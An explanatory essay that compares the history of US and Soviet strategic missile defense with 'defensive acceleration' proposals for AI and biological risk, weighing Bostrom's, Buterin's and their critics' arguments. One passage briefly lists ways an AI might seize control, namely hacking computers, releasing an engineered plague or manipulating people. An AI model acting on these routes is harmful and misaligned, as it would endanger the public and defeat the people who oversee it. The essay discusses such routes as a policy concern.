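# What the history of strategic missile defense implies for defensive acceleration in AI

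## What missile defense and defensive acceleration are

Strategic missile defense is the attempt to stop long-range nuclear missiles in flight before they reach a country's homeland. The United States began work on it in the 1940s and has never fully stopped. Defensive acceleration is a newer idea, current since 2023 among people who worry about artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered diseases. Its supporters want to lower the risk of catastrophe by speeding up protective technologies, such as secure software or quickly developed vaccines, ahead of harmful ones.

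Critics of missile defense, the largest attempt to build a shield against catastrophe, think that it backfired. *You don't understand the offense-defense balance, pt 1*, an essay from the blog The Course Correct, argues that such a failure should worry people who want to build AI shields. It counts anti-ballistic missiles among the defensive technologies that can destabilize, and argues that nearly fifty years of scholarship on attack and defense mostly contradicts what defensive acceleration would suggest.

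### How a long-range missile flies, and where a defense can stop it

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket with a range of more than 5,500 km that lifts one or more nuclear warheads into space and lets them fall on their targets. An ICBM would take about 40 minutes to fly the roughly 11,000 km from North Korea to Boston. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), a study of whether the United States could stop a North Korean attack, divides the flight into boost, midcourse and terminal phases.

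The boost phase lasts three to five minutes, while the rocket engines burn. The bright exhaust plume is easy to see. According to *The Golden Dome Proposal* (2026), a set of slides by Frederick Lamb, the physicist who chaired the society's study, the target at this stage is the missile itself, which has not yet deployed its warhead. One hit therefore stops everything on board. But to reach the missile in time, an interceptor (a missile or other device that destroys an incoming missile or warhead) must typically start within about 500 km of the meeting point, fly at 5 km per second or more, and leave less than a minute after sensors detect the launch. No safe base is that close to a silo deep inside Russia or China.

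Interceptors could be placed in orbit instead, but satellites in low orbit move constantly, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the Earth. The physicists estimated that keeping one interceptor within reach of a single missile from a single launch site would take many hundreds or even thousands of interceptors. For ten missiles launched almost together, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated that 7,800 satellites would be needed, as reported in SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). An attacker can also shorten the time available for interception by using missiles that burn faster. North Korea's liquid-fueled Hwasong-15 burns for an estimated 289 seconds, while its newer solid-fueled Hwasong-18 burns for about 170.

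Midcourse begins when the last engine stops and lasts 20 to 30 minutes, which gives interceptors in Alaska or California time to reach warheads coming from Asia. But space has no air to slow anything down, so a light object and a heavy warhead follow the same path. The attacker can exploit this by releasing cheap decoys along with a warhead so that the defense cannot tell which is which. Even without decoys, the warhead travels in a cloud of spent rocket stages, insulation and other debris. Engineers call picking out the warhead "discrimination". *The Evolution of Homeland Missile Defense*, a history from the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the problem to an Army study of the mid-1950s. The attacker may also explode a nuclear weapon at high altitude to blind the defender's radars and infrared sensors.

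In the terminal phase, which lasts less than a minute, the warhead re-enters the atmosphere at an altitude of about 100 km and falls toward its target. Air resistance strips away the light decoys, but only in the last ten seconds or so. Interceptors must be very near what they protect, so one site can cover little more than a metropolitan area or a military base.

Planners usually want to combine the phases in layers. If each of three layers lets one warhead in five through, and the layers fail independently, only 0.8 percent of warheads (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2) get past all three. Independence is a strong assumption, however, because nuclear explosions can blind the sensors of both the midcourse and terminal layers.

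Strategic defense also has to stop nearly every warhead, a standard that regional defense against shorter-range missiles often does not have to meet. A defense with a 90 percent chance of stopping each warhead has only about a 35 percent chance of stopping all of ten (0.9 to the tenth power), and a single warhead over a large city could kill a million people. Israel's Iron Dome, by contrast, defends against rockets that carry roughly 10 kg of explosive and fly at about 1 km per second, while ICBM warheads travel at more than 7 km per second. A regional defense can miss some of its targets and still be well worth having, so its successes are weak evidence of what a strategic defense could do.

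### The vocabulary of deterrence

Deterrence means persuading an adversary that the losses and risks of an action outweigh the gains. Nuclear strategists distinguish two kinds. Deterrence by punishment threatens retaliation. Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary, gave the standard example in 1964 with his idea of "assured destruction". *Missile Defense and the Offense-Defense Relationship* (Baklitskiy, Cameron and Pifer, 2021) recounts that he thought it enough if US forces could absorb a Soviet first strike and still destroy 20 to 33 percent of the Soviet population and 50 to 75 percent of Soviet industry. Deterrence by denial works by making an attack unlikely to succeed. In the 1980s, American planners hoped that a partial shield would leave Soviet commanders unable to count on destroying enough missile silos and command posts.

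Deterrence by punishment requires a second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. The United States and the Soviet Union both had one by the mid-1960s, because they kept some missiles in hardened silos and others on submarines that the enemy could not reliably find. Strategists called the result mutual assured destruction, since each country could destroy the other no matter who fired first.

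The safety of such a standoff depends on the incentives it creates. Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side gains by striking first during a crisis. Submarines at sea strengthen it because a surprise attack will probably miss them. Multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs) are warheads carried on one missile that can each hit a different target. They weaken crisis stability when the missile sits in a silo, because an attacker might use one or two warheads to destroy as many as ten. Arms race stability is a condition in which neither side feels pressure to enlarge or change its forces in response to the other. It breaks down if, for example, one country adds interceptors and its rival adds warheads to overwhelm them, so that both spend money without becoming safer.

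The offense-defense balance compares what an attacker must spend to achieve a given aim with what the defender must spend to stop it. If an invasion costs three times as much as the defense that would defeat it, the balance is 3:1 and favors the defender. In missile defense, the more common measure is the cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of adding defense against one more attacking unit divided by the cost of that unit. A high cost-exchange ratio favors the attacker. If each additional $10 million warhead requires $30 million of interceptors (invented figures), the ratio is 3 and the attacker can win by buying more warheads. According to CSIS, McNamara's analysts concluded in 1963 that missile defense would cost the United States more than extra missiles would cost the Soviets.

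*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* argues that the balance is always relative to a particular aim. In missile defense, a defender who wants some silos to survive a first strike can let many warheads through and still succeed, but a defender of cities must stop nearly all of them. The same interceptors might therefore be well worth buying to protect silos but not to protect cities.

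### The programs

Seventy years of American and Soviet work come down to a short list.

- Nike-Zeus (1950s to early 1960s): the US Army developed an interceptor with a nuclear warhead and in 1962 flew it close enough to an ICBM target to count as a kill, but Washington never deployed it.
- The Moscow system (1960s to the present): the Soviet Union paraded a nuclear-armed interceptor in 1964 and had a defense of its capital working by 1971, which Russia still maintains in a later version.
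- Sentinel (1967): President Lyndon Johnson's administration proposed a light defense of American cities against the small Chinese arsenal.
- Safeguard (1969): Richard Nixon's administration turned Sentinel into a defense of ICBM silos, but the only site, in North Dakota, opened in 1975 and closed in early 1976 after Congress voted to deactivate it.
- The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty (1972): the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to forgo nationwide defenses and keep only small, local ones.
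- The Strategic Defense Initiative, or SDI (1983): President Ronald Reagan launched research into a shield, partly in space, that he hoped would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete".
- Withdrawal from the treaty (2002): President George W. Bush took the United States out of the ABM Treaty, citing the missiles that North Korea and Iran might build.
- Ground-based Midcourse Defense, or GMD (2004): the United States put into service the first of a planned 44 interceptors in Alaska and California, which destroy warheads by colliding with them.
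- Golden Dome (2025): President Donald Trump ordered a new national shield that is to include interceptors in space, at a cost that CBO puts at about $1.2 trillion over 20 years for a system of the kind his order describes.

The arguments over missile defense changed less than the technology. Werrell (2000), in *Hitting a Bullet with a Bullet*, a history written for the US Air Force's Air University, lists the objections to Nike-Zeus in the late 1950s. Opponents doubted that it could tell warheads from decoys or survive a mass attack, expected nuclear explosions to black out its radars, and worried about its cost. Werrell observes that most of these objections persisted for the next four decades. Kirby (1999), in *National Missile Defense*, written at the Army War College, similarly found that the outcome each time depended on the same questions: whether the threat was real, whether the technology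 could counter it, whether the country could afford it, and whether deployment would upset the strategic balance.

The ambitions of missile defense programs mostly shrank before Golden Dome. The first version of SDI called for some 1,000 interceptors on the ground and more in orbit, while GMD planners settled for 44, meant to stop missiles from North Korea and Iran. Golden Dome reverses the trend. According to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *Golden Dome* (2025), the 2025 order shifts the program's focus from "rogue" states toward peer and near-peer powers, in practice Russia and China. It is uncertain how much of Golden Dome the government will build. In 2026, the government technology news site MeriTalk reported that General Michael Guetlein, who runs the program, had told lawmakers that boost-phase interceptors would not go into production if they proved unaffordable.

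### Defensive acceleration

The phrase "defensive acceleration" comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, whose essay "My techno-optimism" appeared in late November 2023. Fortune (2023) described the essay as a response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. The idea builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older proposal of differential technology development, which means speeding up risk-reducing technologies relative to risk-increasing ones. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, spells out his version as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He argues that developers should favor tools that are more useful for protecting than for destroying, and that these tools must also spread power instead of handing it to a central authority, which may itself become the danger. His examples include air filtering, cheap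 virus tests, vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions, and cryptography that lets people share data without exposing it. Others use the term more loosely. Matt Clifford, whose start-up incubator Entrepreneur First launched a program inspired by Buterin's essay, defined it as "building better defensive technology", in a line quoted on the 80,000 Hours podcast. A national missile shield would fit Clifford's definition but would not easily fit Buterin's, since one government owns it and decides whom it covers.

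### The charges against missile defense

Critics make three objections to strategic missile defense, all of which its defenders dispute. One is that it leads rivals to build larger arsenals. A government that relies on retaliation will respond when a rival learns to block it, most obviously by adding warheads. McNamara predicted in 1963 that the Soviets would answer an American defense with more missiles, and that both countries would merely spend more. The American Physical Society group adds that the reaction may come early, because major weapons take a decade or more to develop and must then stay useful for at least another. Planners therefore have to guess what defenses will exist in 20 years, and they tend to assume the worst.

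Critics also charge that governments and contractors oversold the technology. According to the physicists, the United States has spent about $400 billion on missile defense since 1957, and no system has yet proved effective against a realistic ICBM attack. *Missile Defense for the 21st Century*, from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that supports the program, presents Golden Dome as a way to protect the American people from enemy missiles. CBO's analysts were more guarded, writing that the system they priced "would not be an impenetrable shield" against a large Russian or Chinese attack, as quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Golden Dome Could Cost $1.2 Trillion Over 20 Years, CBO Says*.

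The remaining objection is that defenses make deterrence less stable. A defense too limited to stop a full attack might still stop a weakened one. In a crisis, its owner could be tempted to strike first, destroy most of the enemy's missiles on the ground and use the defense to intercept the few that survive. The other side, anticipating this, may decide to fire before its missiles are destroyed.

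Baklitskiy and colleagues argue that strategic defenses remain ineffective against all but the most limited threats, yet still unsettle the nuclear balance because Russia, China, France and Britain base their plans on what the defenses may one day become. They call this a paradox, since an ineffective defense would seem to give other countries no reason to worry.

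## The case for building defensive technology first

People who want to build defenses first usually start from doubt that bans work. In his 2002 paper *Existential Risks*, Bostrom argued that it is probably impossible to prevent the development of any feasible technology with large commercial potential, because the world has many independent powers and nobody can watch them all. A leaky ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy ozone, since a little cheating does little harm, but not for a tiny machine that copies itself in the wild, where one breach could kill everyone.

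Bostrom argued that people can still influence how fast technologies arrive and in what order. He proposed holding back dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that make other technologies less hazardous. The order matters because a secret is hard to contain once many countries share it, so defenses against nanotechnology should be in place before many independent powers can attack with it. He also wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors developed as early as possible, and biological weapons delayed as long as possible.

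This original version includes restrictions on dangerous technology, which some later versions leave out. In the nanotechnology scenario that leads up to the principle, Bostrom wanted governments to restrict and monitor the dangerous machines until reliable countermeasures existed, and in the extreme case to use force against a country that refused. He also wrote that advances that help attackers and defenders equally are neutral unless "countries we identify as responsible" make them, in which case the added lead over potential enemies is a benefit.

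This strategy depends on judging correctly which technologies protect. Bostrom's list of protective technologies included surveillance and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He hoped superintelligence would speed up defenses against nanotechnology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would now put superintelligence on such a list, and he expects surveillance to increase risk by default. He also counts Reagan's missile shield among the ambiguous cases.

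### What the Oxford researchers added

In *Differential technology development*, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) adapt Bostrom's idea for research funders and regulators. They suggest looking across a portfolio of technologies for ones that reduce a specific risk from another, and then changing the timing of development. They describe this as one way to generate policy options, not a substitute for wider governance. The approach is useful only where someone can foresee what a technology will do and can speed up or slow down its development.

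Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development*, which is based partly on that paper, cites the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States era, as a precedent. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors, and they also developed and spread techniques for defending cities under siege, to make aggressive war impractical.

Sandberg distinguishes three ways to make a dangerous technology safer. Safety technologies, such as coded locks on nuclear weapons, modify the dangerous technology itself. Defensive technologies, such as airbags, reduce the harm it does without changing it. Substitutes, such as solar panels in place of coal plants, provide the same benefit at less risk. Missile interceptors and vaccines are both defensive technologies by this definition, although they have little else in common.

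His review of past bans supports Bostrom's pessimism, with some exceptions. None of the bans he examined was completely effective, but bans can work when a technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides. They tend to fail when people can make the technology cheaply and out of sight. The US government tried to limit the spread of strong encryption in the 1990s and largely failed because code crosses borders easily.

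Speeding up a technology takes less agreement than holding one back. When any one of many groups can release a dangerous invention, the chance that one of them does so by mistake approaches certainty as the number of groups grows. Sandberg points out that the same arithmetic helps a protective project, which needs only one willing funder. In a hypothetical case with 20 funders, each with an independent 10 percent chance of backing a useful vaccine, the chance that at least one backs it is about 88 percent (1 − 0.9^20).

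Early support can also be self-reinforcing. The price of solar modules has fallen by about 20 percent with every doubling of the total shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 percent. Sandberg expects the best results where a tool acts directly on the problem, improves on something that already exists and spreads cheaply. New encryption that can withstand quantum computers is a clear example, since engineers foresee the threat and are working to finish before it arrives. He expects the approach to fail where one side's gain is the other's loss, or where the participants believe it is, as nuclear rivals often do.

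### Buterin's argument

Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) gave the idea a political purpose. He agrees with enthusiasts such as Andreessen that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does harm. But he does not think the pursuit of profit will lead people to develop the right technologies. The ozone layer is recovering because governments signed the Montreal Protocol, and solar power became cheap after decades of deliberate effort by people worried about the climate.

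Buterin thinks AI calls for more caution than earlier inventions because it may surpass human beings and, in the worst case, could kill them all. He also worries about the usual remedies. A single international project to build superintelligence could become a world government in practice, and licensing would leave the technology to a few companies. Past dictators could not watch everyone or fight without soldiers willing to obey. AI could remove both limits, and a small elite might then hold power permanently. Buterin ran nine small polls on social media asking whether people would rather see one group monopolize advanced AI or everyone wait ten years for it, and the majority chose to wait in all nine.

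Buterin therefore looks for protection that does not require a powerful protector. In a world where defense is easy, fewer people die and less property is destroyed, and he argues that such a world is also freer. He thinks Switzerland, which leaves a great deal of power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, could survive among stronger neighbors partly because of its mountains. Highland terrain likewise helped the stateless societies of Zomia, in Asia, stay independent. He calls the open Eurasian steppe, which offered no such barrier, the opposite of a governance utopia.

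These cases illustrate the argument more than they prove it. Buterin gives Swiss political strategy part of the credit. Mountains are also an unusually pure defense, because an attacking army cannot bring them along as it can its air defenses.

Buterin advised a project that let people direct donations to public goods, and he proposed letting participants also take money away from recipients they considered harmful. Many people hated the idea. He concluded that groups are much worse at responding together to harms than to benefits, and that even democratic organizations often leave decisions about harms to a central board. Defensive technology can make some of these coercive decisions unnecessary. Governments have less reason to invade people's privacy in pursuit of hackers if software is secure, and less reason to go after people who spread a disease if vaccines arrive quickly. Buterin accepts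 that this does not work everywhere, since nobody wants to wear body armor all the time.

In his 2025 essay, Buterin adds that defenses should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge". This is a clear break with Bostrom, who was willing to favor responsible countries. To support his distrust of central authorities, Buterin cites the possibility that government-funded research caused the Covid pandemic, and the years the World Health Organization took to acknowledge that the virus was airborne. A tool meets his standard if it would still make the world safer in the hands of someone its inventor distrusts, as an air filter clearly would.

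### Four kinds of defense

Buterin sorts defenses by whether they protect the physical or the digital world. He divides physical defense into protection against large-scale threats, such as war, and microscopic ones, such as viruses. He divides digital defense by whether reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where they usually can, such as computer break-ins, and "info defense" covers cases where they often cannot, such as the spread of disputed claims.

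Buterin classes anti-missile systems as large-scale physical defense, but he considers resilient infrastructure more underrated. He argues that most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from the collapse of supply chains rather than the initial blast and radiation. Tools that let communities live without distant suppliers could therefore save many people, and they are unlikely to be useful for attack. Satellite internet helped keep Ukraine connected during the Russian invasion. These preparations don't intercept missiles, but a rival might still worry about a country that had become much better at surviving retaliation.

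For biological threats, Buterin imagines a world that could make vaccines locally within a month of a pandemic's start, while cleaner indoor air slowed the spread. His examples of cyber defense include browsers that isolate programs from the rest of a computer, and secure chips in phones. As evidence that strong protection is possible, he noted in 2023 that anonymous thieves could take hundreds of billions of dollars in cryptocurrency if they could break into its owners' digital wallets, yet most of it had stayed safe for over a decade.

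Info defense fits the scheme least well. Buterin's favorite example is Community Notes, which adds corrections to posts on the social network X when users from across the political spectrum approve of them. He concedes that critics could fairly accuse him of stretching the definition of defense to include some of these tools, since they mostly help well-meaning people agree.

### Who has taken up the idea

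The idea has since spread to investors, researchers and AI companies, and each group has changed it. In *Introducing def/acc at EF*, Clifford (2024) offered founders $125,000 for 8 percent of a defensive start-up, plus another $125,000 on terms to be set later. He writes that people can respond to a dangerous technology by banning or regulating it ("blunt the spear") or by building better defensive technology ("strengthen the shield"), and he calls the second "close to a free lunch". He is also keener on missile defense than Buterin is, though its critics deny that it is a free lunch. Clifford remarks that a recent book about how a nuclear war might unfold would end happily after a few pages if the United States had better missile defenses.

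Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025), of the research organization Forethought, describe their program in *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* as defensive acceleration specialized to AI. They want to speed up applications that reduce the gravest risks, and they choose not to work on slowing down risky ones. They argue that slowing things down provokes opposition and may fail if another developer steps in, whereas anyone can speed things up without asking permission.

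They acknowledge that this may achieve little, because a company might have built the same tool anyway or new models might make it obsolete. The effort can still be worthwhile if the tool arrives at a crucial moment or its head start lasts, so they favor applications that the market neglects. They also count it against an application if work on it speeds up AI in general.

The AI companies mostly practice defensive acceleration by giving defenders new capabilities early. According to Lawfare, Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets organizations such as Apple and the Linux Foundation use its AI to find and fix weaknesses in their own code before attackers find them. OpenAI gives qualifying defenders tiered access to a model adapted for cybersecurity, and calls this "controlled acceleration". Early access for defenders closely follows Bostrom's preferred sequence, but it is further from Buterin's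 because a company decides who counts as a defender.

The head start may be short. CyberScoop warns that restrictions on access can only be temporary because competitors soon catch up. Early research suggests that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released for anyone to download and modify, may already match the leading American models at cybersecurity. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026).

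### Is there time to build defenses?

That warning is relevant to the criticism Buterin found most compelling. If powerful AI were 50 years away, people could build all the defenses he describes. But many AI safety researchers expected AI that matches human abilities within about three years, and superintelligence perhaps three years after that. They told him that on such a schedule, speeding up the good technologies is not enough, and governments must also slow down the dangerous ones.

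Buterin admitted that his first essay had offered no specific way to do so. In it, he had left superintelligence largely outside the four domains and suggested merging human minds with AI, starting with tools that extend human thinking. In 2025, he asked what regulation he would support if the danger were high and only about five years away.

He is wary of rules that fit only current technology. A California bill, SB-1047, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, but the Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million. Governments also tend to exempt their militaries, which he considers the most likely source of an AI catastrophe.

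His first proposal is to make the users of an AI system legally liable for the harm it causes and, if they cannot pay, the companies that develop it or offer it as a service. He would consider extending liability to the owners of any equipment that an AI takes over while causing a catastrophe. A laboratory or data center would then have a financial reason to secure its machines in advance, so liability would encourage spending on defense as well as restrain AI developers.

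If liability proved too weak, Buterin would want the capacity to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years. In one design, every new industrial AI machine would contain a chip that stops it from running unless three international bodies all sign an approval each week. At least one of them would have no military ties. Each approval would apply to all of the machines, so the three bodies could not shut down one country's computers while keeping another's running. Consumer devices would be exempt.

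He calls both measures stopgaps, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. They are meant to allow time to build defenses against the main ways an AI might seize control: hacking computers, releasing an engineered plague, or manipulating people.

In this reply, Buterin concedes most of the objection, since defenses now need restraint to give them time. A chip requirement would not reach machines already in use, so governments would have to adopt it years before the emergency. They would also have to trust three institutions with the power to switch off the world's industrial computing. That seems inconsistent with Buterin's opposition to central control, even if the all-or-nothing design limits favoritism. Two years is also a short time to refit buildings or replace insecure software. Buterin answers that a year of emergency effort may be worth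 a hundred years of complacency, but he offers no evidence for that ratio.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, is pessimistic about defensive acceleration because defenses would have to work well enough against every kind of weapon of mass destruction, and more time would not remove that requirement. Layers of missile defense reinforce one another because a warhead must get past them all, but an attacker facing separate defenses against different threats needs only one of them to fail. If four such defenses each had a 90 percent chance of holding, and failed independently, the chance that all four would hold would be about 66 percent (0.9^4). The agenda grants that defensive acceleration may still avert some of the risks.

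### Damage, deterrence and restraint

Supporters of defensive technology often conflate three claims: that defenses limit damage, deter attackers, and remove the need for restraint. Evidence for one may be weak evidence for the others.

The claim that defensive technology reduces damage is the easiest to support. Airbags save lives even though they don't prevent crashes, and vaccines protect people whether or not an outbreak was deliberate. Researchers can test the claim by comparing the harm with and without the defense, allowing for attackers' efforts to get around it.

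Deterrence depends on what an attacker believes and what else the attacker could do. The Mohists hoped that rulers would give up wars they could not win, which is deterrence by denial. Denial could matter a great deal in biology. A threat of retaliation does little to deter an attacker who expects to stay unknown, and Buterin notes that someone could release an engineered virus without anyone learning who made it. But no defense can deter a laboratory accident, and predictions about deterrence have a poor record. Sandberg recounts that when Hiram Maxim was asked whether his machine gun would make war more terrible, he answered that it would make war impossible.

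Hardly any of the main advocates claim that defenses make restraint unnecessary. Bostrom wanted to slow dangerous technologies, Sandbrink and colleagues allow for halting them, and even Clifford says that technology alone will not save us. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September 2026 that the strongest argument he saw for quickly training much smarter models was the need for defenses against other AI, but that this must not become an excuse for recklessness. In an essay that month, he argued that neither the industry nor governments were ready for the growing risks (Fortune, 2026). He also called on leading laboratories to pace their work voluntarily until the industry had safety standards (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI chief scientist argues for AI research slowdown*, 2026).

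Buterin promises that defenses will reduce the need for governments to restrain the public through censorship, mandates and surveillance. Limits on the people who build dangerous technology are a separate matter, though the two are easy to confuse. A good vaccine makes quarantines less necessary, but it does not excuse carelessness in a laboratory that makes viruses more contagious. In the long run, however, Buterin's plan does rely on defenses to replace limits on developers too, because he expects any pause in computing to stop being effective within years, after which the defenses would have to be good enough without it.

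## The case that missile defense is a warning for AI

Some people who worry about AI and engineered diseases think supporters of defensive acceleration expect too much of it, and cite missile defense as a warning. The broadest of these criticisms is the 2026 essay on the offense-defense balance from The Course Correct. It criticizes "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that people can become safe from these threats mainly by inventing better protection, but does not oppose defensive technology itself.

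Before the First World War, many European leaders believed new technology had made attack quick and decisive, a belief scholars call the "cult of the offensive". Their offensive plans helped bring about the war. The essayist sees a "cult of the defensive" today, in which people trust new technology to make attacks not worth attempting. The essayist thinks peace depends more on statecraft: alliances, investigation of threats, and institutions able to stop them. The essay mentions anti-ballistic missiles only in passing and bases most of its argument on an imaginary example.

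### Three invented countries

*What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* (1998), by the international relations scholars Glaser and Kaufmann, defines the balance as the ratio of the attacker's costs to the defender's. Even one attacker with one army has no single balance, because the ratio depends on the target and on how much of it the attacker wants. For example, an imaginary Countryland wants to seize half of mountainous Nationplace. The invasion would cost three times as much as the defense needed to stop it, so the balance is 3:1 and favors the defender. If Countryland wanted all of Nationplace, the defenders would have to spread their forces over more ground, and the balance might be only 1:1. Attacking Stateground, which has long, exposed coasts, would cost half as much as defending it, so the balance there is 1:2.

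But either country might attack first. Nationplace has built its army for offense and Countryland is hard to protect, so attacking Countryland would cost Nationplace a sixth of what Countryland would have to spend to stop the attack (1:6). The essayist multiplies the two ratios, 3/1 × 1/6 = 1/2, and calls the result the compound balance. It is less than one, so it favors offense for both countries.

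The product is the cost of attacking divided by the cost of defending, against a rival who spends the same amount either way. It is always equal for the two sides. Countryland needs $3 to overcome a dollar of Nationplace's defense and $6 to stop a dollar of its offense, so attacking costs Countryland half as much as defending. Nationplace needs about 17 cents to overcome a dollar of Countryland's defense and about 33 cents to stop a dollar of its offense, so attacking costs it half as much too.

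The product does not show whether either country would gain from a war or how the victim could retaliate, which is a serious omission for nuclear weapons. Between two countries with large arsenals and no working shield, attack is much cheaper than defense for both. The product would strongly favor offense, even though fear of retaliation gives both countries a good reason not to attack. If one of them then built a shield, the product would shift toward defense, which is the change that critics of missile defense consider dangerous. The compound balance therefore cannot explain why anti-ballistic missiles would be destabilizing.

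The last part of the example comes closer to an explanation. Countryland builds impenetrable walls along its borders with both neighbors. Nationplace's attack now costs as much as the defense against it, and the product for Nationplace and Countryland rises to 3:1. But Stateground has secretly stockpiled a highly contagious biological weapon. It had never used the weapon because the disease might have spread back across the border, and Stateground was too poor to protect its own people. The walls would now keep the disease inside Countryland, so Stateground can attack much more safely. The essayist supposes that the compound balance between Stateground and Countryland becomes 1:50.

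| | Before the walls | After the walls |
|---|---|---|
| Countryland attacks Nationplace | 3:1 | 3:1 |
| Nationplace attacks Countryland | 1:6 | 1:1 |
| Product for Countryland and Nationplace | 1:2 | 3:1 |
| Product for Countryland and Stateground | not given | 1:50 |

The essayist judges the whole system by the geometric mean of the last two products, √(3 × 0.02), which is about 0.24, or roughly 1:4. The system still favored offense, even though the walls improved one balance.

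That last step is arbitrary, and the essayist admits that it is an open question how to combine the balances. An ordinary average of 3 and 0.02 is about 1.5, which favors defense. If the ratios are inverted to defense cost over attack cost, the average is about 25, which strongly favors offense. The geometric mean avoids this inconsistency, but it still gives an invasion and a plague equal weight. Giving the conflict with Nationplace four-fifths of the weight moves the result to about 1.1:1, slightly in favor of defense. The calculation also leaves out the third pair of countries, Nationplace and Stateground.

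Averages have a worse problem when one of the dangers is catastrophic. If the balance with Nationplace improved beyond 50:1, the geometric mean would favor defense, even though Stateground's weapon would be as dangerous as before. The essayist mentions two alternatives: weighting each conflict by the harm it could do, or asking whether any single conflict has crossed a threshold. The second seems better suited to catastrophic risk, since a strong border doesn't protect people from a plague.

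The story does show that a defense can make someone's attack safer, which critics also fear from missile defense. But a missile shield might make its owner more willing to strike first, whereas Countryland's walls make its enemy more willing to attack. The remedy is also less simple than the essayist suggests. Countryland could ally with Stateground, but because the stockpile is secret, Countryland may not know that it has a special reason to do so. The example therefore supports the case for good intelligence at least as much as the case for diplomacy.

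### New weapons in response to shields

In *Doubting Deterrence by Denial* (2025), Conrad Kunadu asks whether defenses discourage attackers or redirect them. He distinguishes between vertical proliferation, in which an adversary improves the weapons it is already good at making, and horizontal proliferation, in which it acquires a wider range of weapons. A defense against one kind of attack makes horizontal proliferation more attractive. As a precedent, he cites the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union developed MIRVs, decoys and maneuverable warheads to get past each other's missile defenses.

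Kunadu thinks deterrence by denial may only shift an arms race from more and bigger weapons to more adaptable ones, although its supporters often hope it will avoid the arms races that offensive weapons cause. The risk of this shift is greatest with general-purpose technologies, because an attacker who finds one route blocked can easily try another. A vaccine against one virus, for example, might lead a skilled attacker to choose a different virus.

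The MIRV led to arsenals that were both larger and more varied, so it does not fit this contrast neatly. According to *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), an article in the Texas National Security Review, American policymakers first promoted MIRVs partly to counter Soviet missile defenses. They assumed that nobody would match American miniaturization for a generation. The Soviets soon developed their own MIRVs and put them on heavier missiles that could each carry more warheads. The total number of warheads rose greatly, and both sides' silos became more vulnerable.

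The article treats this as a case of the "fallacy of the last move", the mistaken belief that one new weapon will bring a lasting advantage because the rival will have no effective reply. People who expect a defense to end a contest can make the same mistake. Here the attacker made it, so the history is a warning against technological optimism on both sides.

Kunadu's other main objection is that a defense deters only if potential attackers know about it and expect it to work. Governments can show resolve by spending heavily, but that does not prove a defense works. He cites BioWatch, an American program to detect biological attacks, as a costly effort undermined by poor technology. The most convincing evidence would be details of how a defense performs, but those details may also help an attacker defeat it. For instance, a country that proved it could tell warheads from decoys might show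 its rival how to make better decoys.

States have intelligence services that study one another's defenses, but a small group or a lone attacker may not notice them. Kunadu gives the examples of Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to spread anthrax in 1993 before its chemical attack in 1995, and Bruce Ivins, whom investigators suspected of the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States. Publicizing defenses to reach such people might give them ideas for a different kind of attack.

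This dilemma is worst when a defense relies on recognizing an attack, because an attacker who studies how the defense works can learn what to disguise. Some other defenses still work after their details are published. Engineers publish the methods behind modern encryption, but an attacker who studies them still lacks the key. An air filter keeps removing germs after everyone has read its specifications.

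Kunadu argues that even where signaling is possible, protection does not produce it automatically. Deterrence requires public tests, certification and intelligence about what adversaries believe. It can also require secrecy that makes other dangers worse. For example, military planners may want to keep the workings of a powerful AI system confidential, while outsiders may need to inspect it to find out whether it is safe.

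Some methods of denial are offensive. Kunadu describes a proposal by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan for deterrence by denial in cyberspace, under which the United States would carry out more operations to cripple adversaries' capabilities. A rival targeted by these operations would have little reason to see them as defensive.

### The lesson drawn from SDI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) use missile defense to argue more simply that money may not be enough to overcome an attacker's advantage. Their paper is best known for proposing that great powers threaten sabotage to deter one another from seizing dominance in AI. In a short passage on SDI, they write that despite significant investment an impermeable defense "proved unfeasible, and offense remained dominant".

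Hendrycks and his coauthors cite this history in response to the argument that wide access to AI would help defenders more than attackers. They think it would often help attackers more. In biology, a new pathogen can multiply and spread while researchers are still working on a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. In power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure, software often goes without security fixes for years. Operators may be unable to interrupt a service to install a fix, the software's developer may have gone out of business, or other equipment may work only with the old version. Defenders have to deal with every weakness, because an attacker needs to find only one.

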